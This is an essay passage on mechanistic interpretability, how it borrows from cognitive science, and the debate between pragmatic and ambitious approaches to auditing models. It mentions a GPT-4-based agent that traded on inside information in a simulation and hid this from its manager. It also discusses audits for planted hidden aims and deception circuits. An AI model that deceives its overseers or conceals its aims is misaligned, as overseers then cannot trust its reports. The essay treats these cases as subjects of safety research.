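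True explanations can improve alarms by showing which internal states to watch, but explanations change as research proceeds. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a shape. Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader account. These revisions are good progress for a science, but they would be alarming to someone who had certified a system as safe based on the 2023 explanation.

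A dangerous mechanism matters to safety researchers whether or not people share it. It may matter more if they don't, because people then can't anticipate it by intuition. A mechanism found only in machines is less useful to psychologists. Schut and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues mention, recovered ideas that a chess-playing network had discovered for itself. Such ideas can teach people to play better, but they are poor evidence of how people already play. When people and models share a weakness, though, a century of experiments on people can help researchers predict where the models will fail.

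### Psychologists' methods in AI research, and AI tools in psychology

Visual search is a good example of a shared weakness. People take about the same time to find a green dot among red dots however many red dots there are. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer as the number of items grows, because no single feature distinguishes the target and people have to check the items one by one. When rushed, they make many more mistakes.

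In *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Princeton University's AI Lab, Ananthaswamy reports that Declan Campbell, Tom Griffiths and colleagues gave both tasks to four models that process images and text. Adding distractors did not affect the models' accuracy with the dots, but it rapidly lowered their accuracy with the letters. The researchers suspect that the models, like hurried people, mix up the features of different objects, as in the errors that Ku and colleagues describe. From this, a developer can predict failures in kinds of crowded scenes that nobody has tested. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

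Other Princeton researchers borrow from neuroscience the practice of studying regions instead of single cells, and treat attention heads as the regions. A Llama model with 8 billion weights has 1,024 heads, too many to test every combination. Andrew Nam and colleagues developed Causal Head Gating, a method that learns how much of each head's output to let through and sorts the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that make no difference. Ordinary lesion studies are mainly used to find the parts a system needs, but heads that interfere matter at least as much to someone correcting a fault, because turning them down might improve the model.

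Nam's group also wants to evaluate models the way psychologists evaluate people, by testing a sample. Researchers would train perhaps 30 copies of a model from different random starting points and report how much the scores vary. This would be valuable for claims about a type of model, but less useful to a company with one very expensive model, since its customers will use that copy and not the average one.

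Ananthaswamy begins with a case of deception in which an agent based on GPT-4 traded shares on inside information in a simulation and then hid this from its manager. The studies in the article concern errors and attention heads, however, so they do not yet show that psychology's methods can uncover deception. Comparing an answer with the truth can reveal an error, but establishing deception also requires evidence that the model represented the truth and said something else.

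Cognitive science has already benefited from AI safety research. Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in 2022 while trying to understand how language models learn from their input, and Ji-An and colleagues later compared those heads with a theory of human memory. Anthropic also helped develop sparse autoencoders for language models. Brinkmann and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Futrell and Mahowald cite, used them to look for grammatical concepts that a model represents in the same way across languages. Safety researchers had no particular interest in free recall or grammatical gender, but their tools were useful to others because they were general, unlike a filter built to detect one dangerous topic.

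### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about strategy, and the outcome will partly determine how general such tools become. Neel Nanda and other supporters of pragmatic interpretability argue that researchers can make AI safer without fully understanding it. They propose choosing tasks that resemble future problems but can be measured on today's models, such as finding a planted aim. They would then use whatever method works best, even one that ignores the model's internals. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of this approach.

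Supporters of ambitious interpretability, such as Leo Gao, want a complete account of a model because a partial one cannot rule out a danger in the part that nobody has explained. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it has found no circuit for deception, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. Gao plans to start with loose standards for a good explanation and tighten them as the methods improve, eventually requiring, for example, that a circuit be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains.

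The main argument against the ambitious programme is the amount of computation it needs. Building one kind of replacement network, which rewrites a model's computations as readable features, can take thousands of hours of graphics-processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and the largest models are far bigger. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to read, for example by forcing most of their weights to be zero. It is unclear whether this will work for the most capable models.

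The auditing results support the pragmatic demand to compare every internal method with a simple alternative. Without that comparison, the regulation example would look like a major success for sparse autoencoders. The results do not refute the ambitious case, because its supporters already accept that present tools fall far short. They are also right that only a nearly complete account of a model would justify the claim that it contains no hidden aim. Nobody has such an account of a large model, so developers cannot justify that claim today, whichever strategy they prefer. Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of a model the analysis covered and combining the analysis with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

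Cognitive scientists have reasons to care which strategy prevails. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* criticises much earlier interpretability work for stopping at scientific discovery instead of improving models. If laboratories accept that criticism and find that written instructions are enough to improve models, they will have less reason to build the tools that psychologists have been borrowing. But psychologists could also adopt the pragmatic test, by asking whether knowing a model's mechanism helps them predict what people do better than a simple model of behaviour does.

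### Can anyone explain a large model briefly?

Both strategies would suffer if large models had no explanation short enough for people to understand. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model "succinctly enough for humans to grasp". A terabyte can hold the plain text of roughly a million books. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a related argument about systems that detect pedestrians in images. He said that if simple rules could do this, engineers would have solved the problem long before neural networks did.

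In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. For example, the equation for a pendulum, together with its starting position, replaces an endless list of later positions. A compressed computer file is also shorter than the original, but it is no easier to understand. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks use to handle new cases. They call the conjecture that people can understand these algorithms the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they do not claim to have proved it.

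The size of a model is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it seems, because much of a terabyte may consist of facts that can't be deduced from a short rule, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The procedure for retrieving these facts might still be simple, as the formula for factual recall suggests. On the other hand, language models seem to do arithmetic with many narrow rules rather than a single short one. And even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have a readable meaning, an explanation that listed them all would be several hundred thousand entries long, which is not short.

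Futrell and Mahowald reply to Hendrycks, Hiscott and Hinton with evidence from the history of linguistics. Human language is also extremely complex, and it comes from a brain that nobody can read in full. Yet linguists have found concepts, such as the subject of a sentence or the gap in a question, that predict how people will judge sentences they have never heard. These concepts have also helped researchers understand language models, although no engineer built them in. Futrell and Mahowald think that pessimism about explaining complex behaviour has helped distance AI developers from linguistics, and that linguists who dismiss the models make this worse.

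Linguistics is a good answer to the claim that complex behaviour cannot have a compact explanation, but it is weaker as reassurance about safety. Linguists have spent decades on one human ability, and their theories describe which sentences are grammatical, not what a speaker will decide to say. These theories are compact partly because they leave out slips of the tongue and unfinished sentences, which linguists can usually treat as noise. A similarly compact account of the model that praised Anthropic's employees might correctly describe its conversations with everyone else but omit the praise, which is the behaviour an auditor needed to find.
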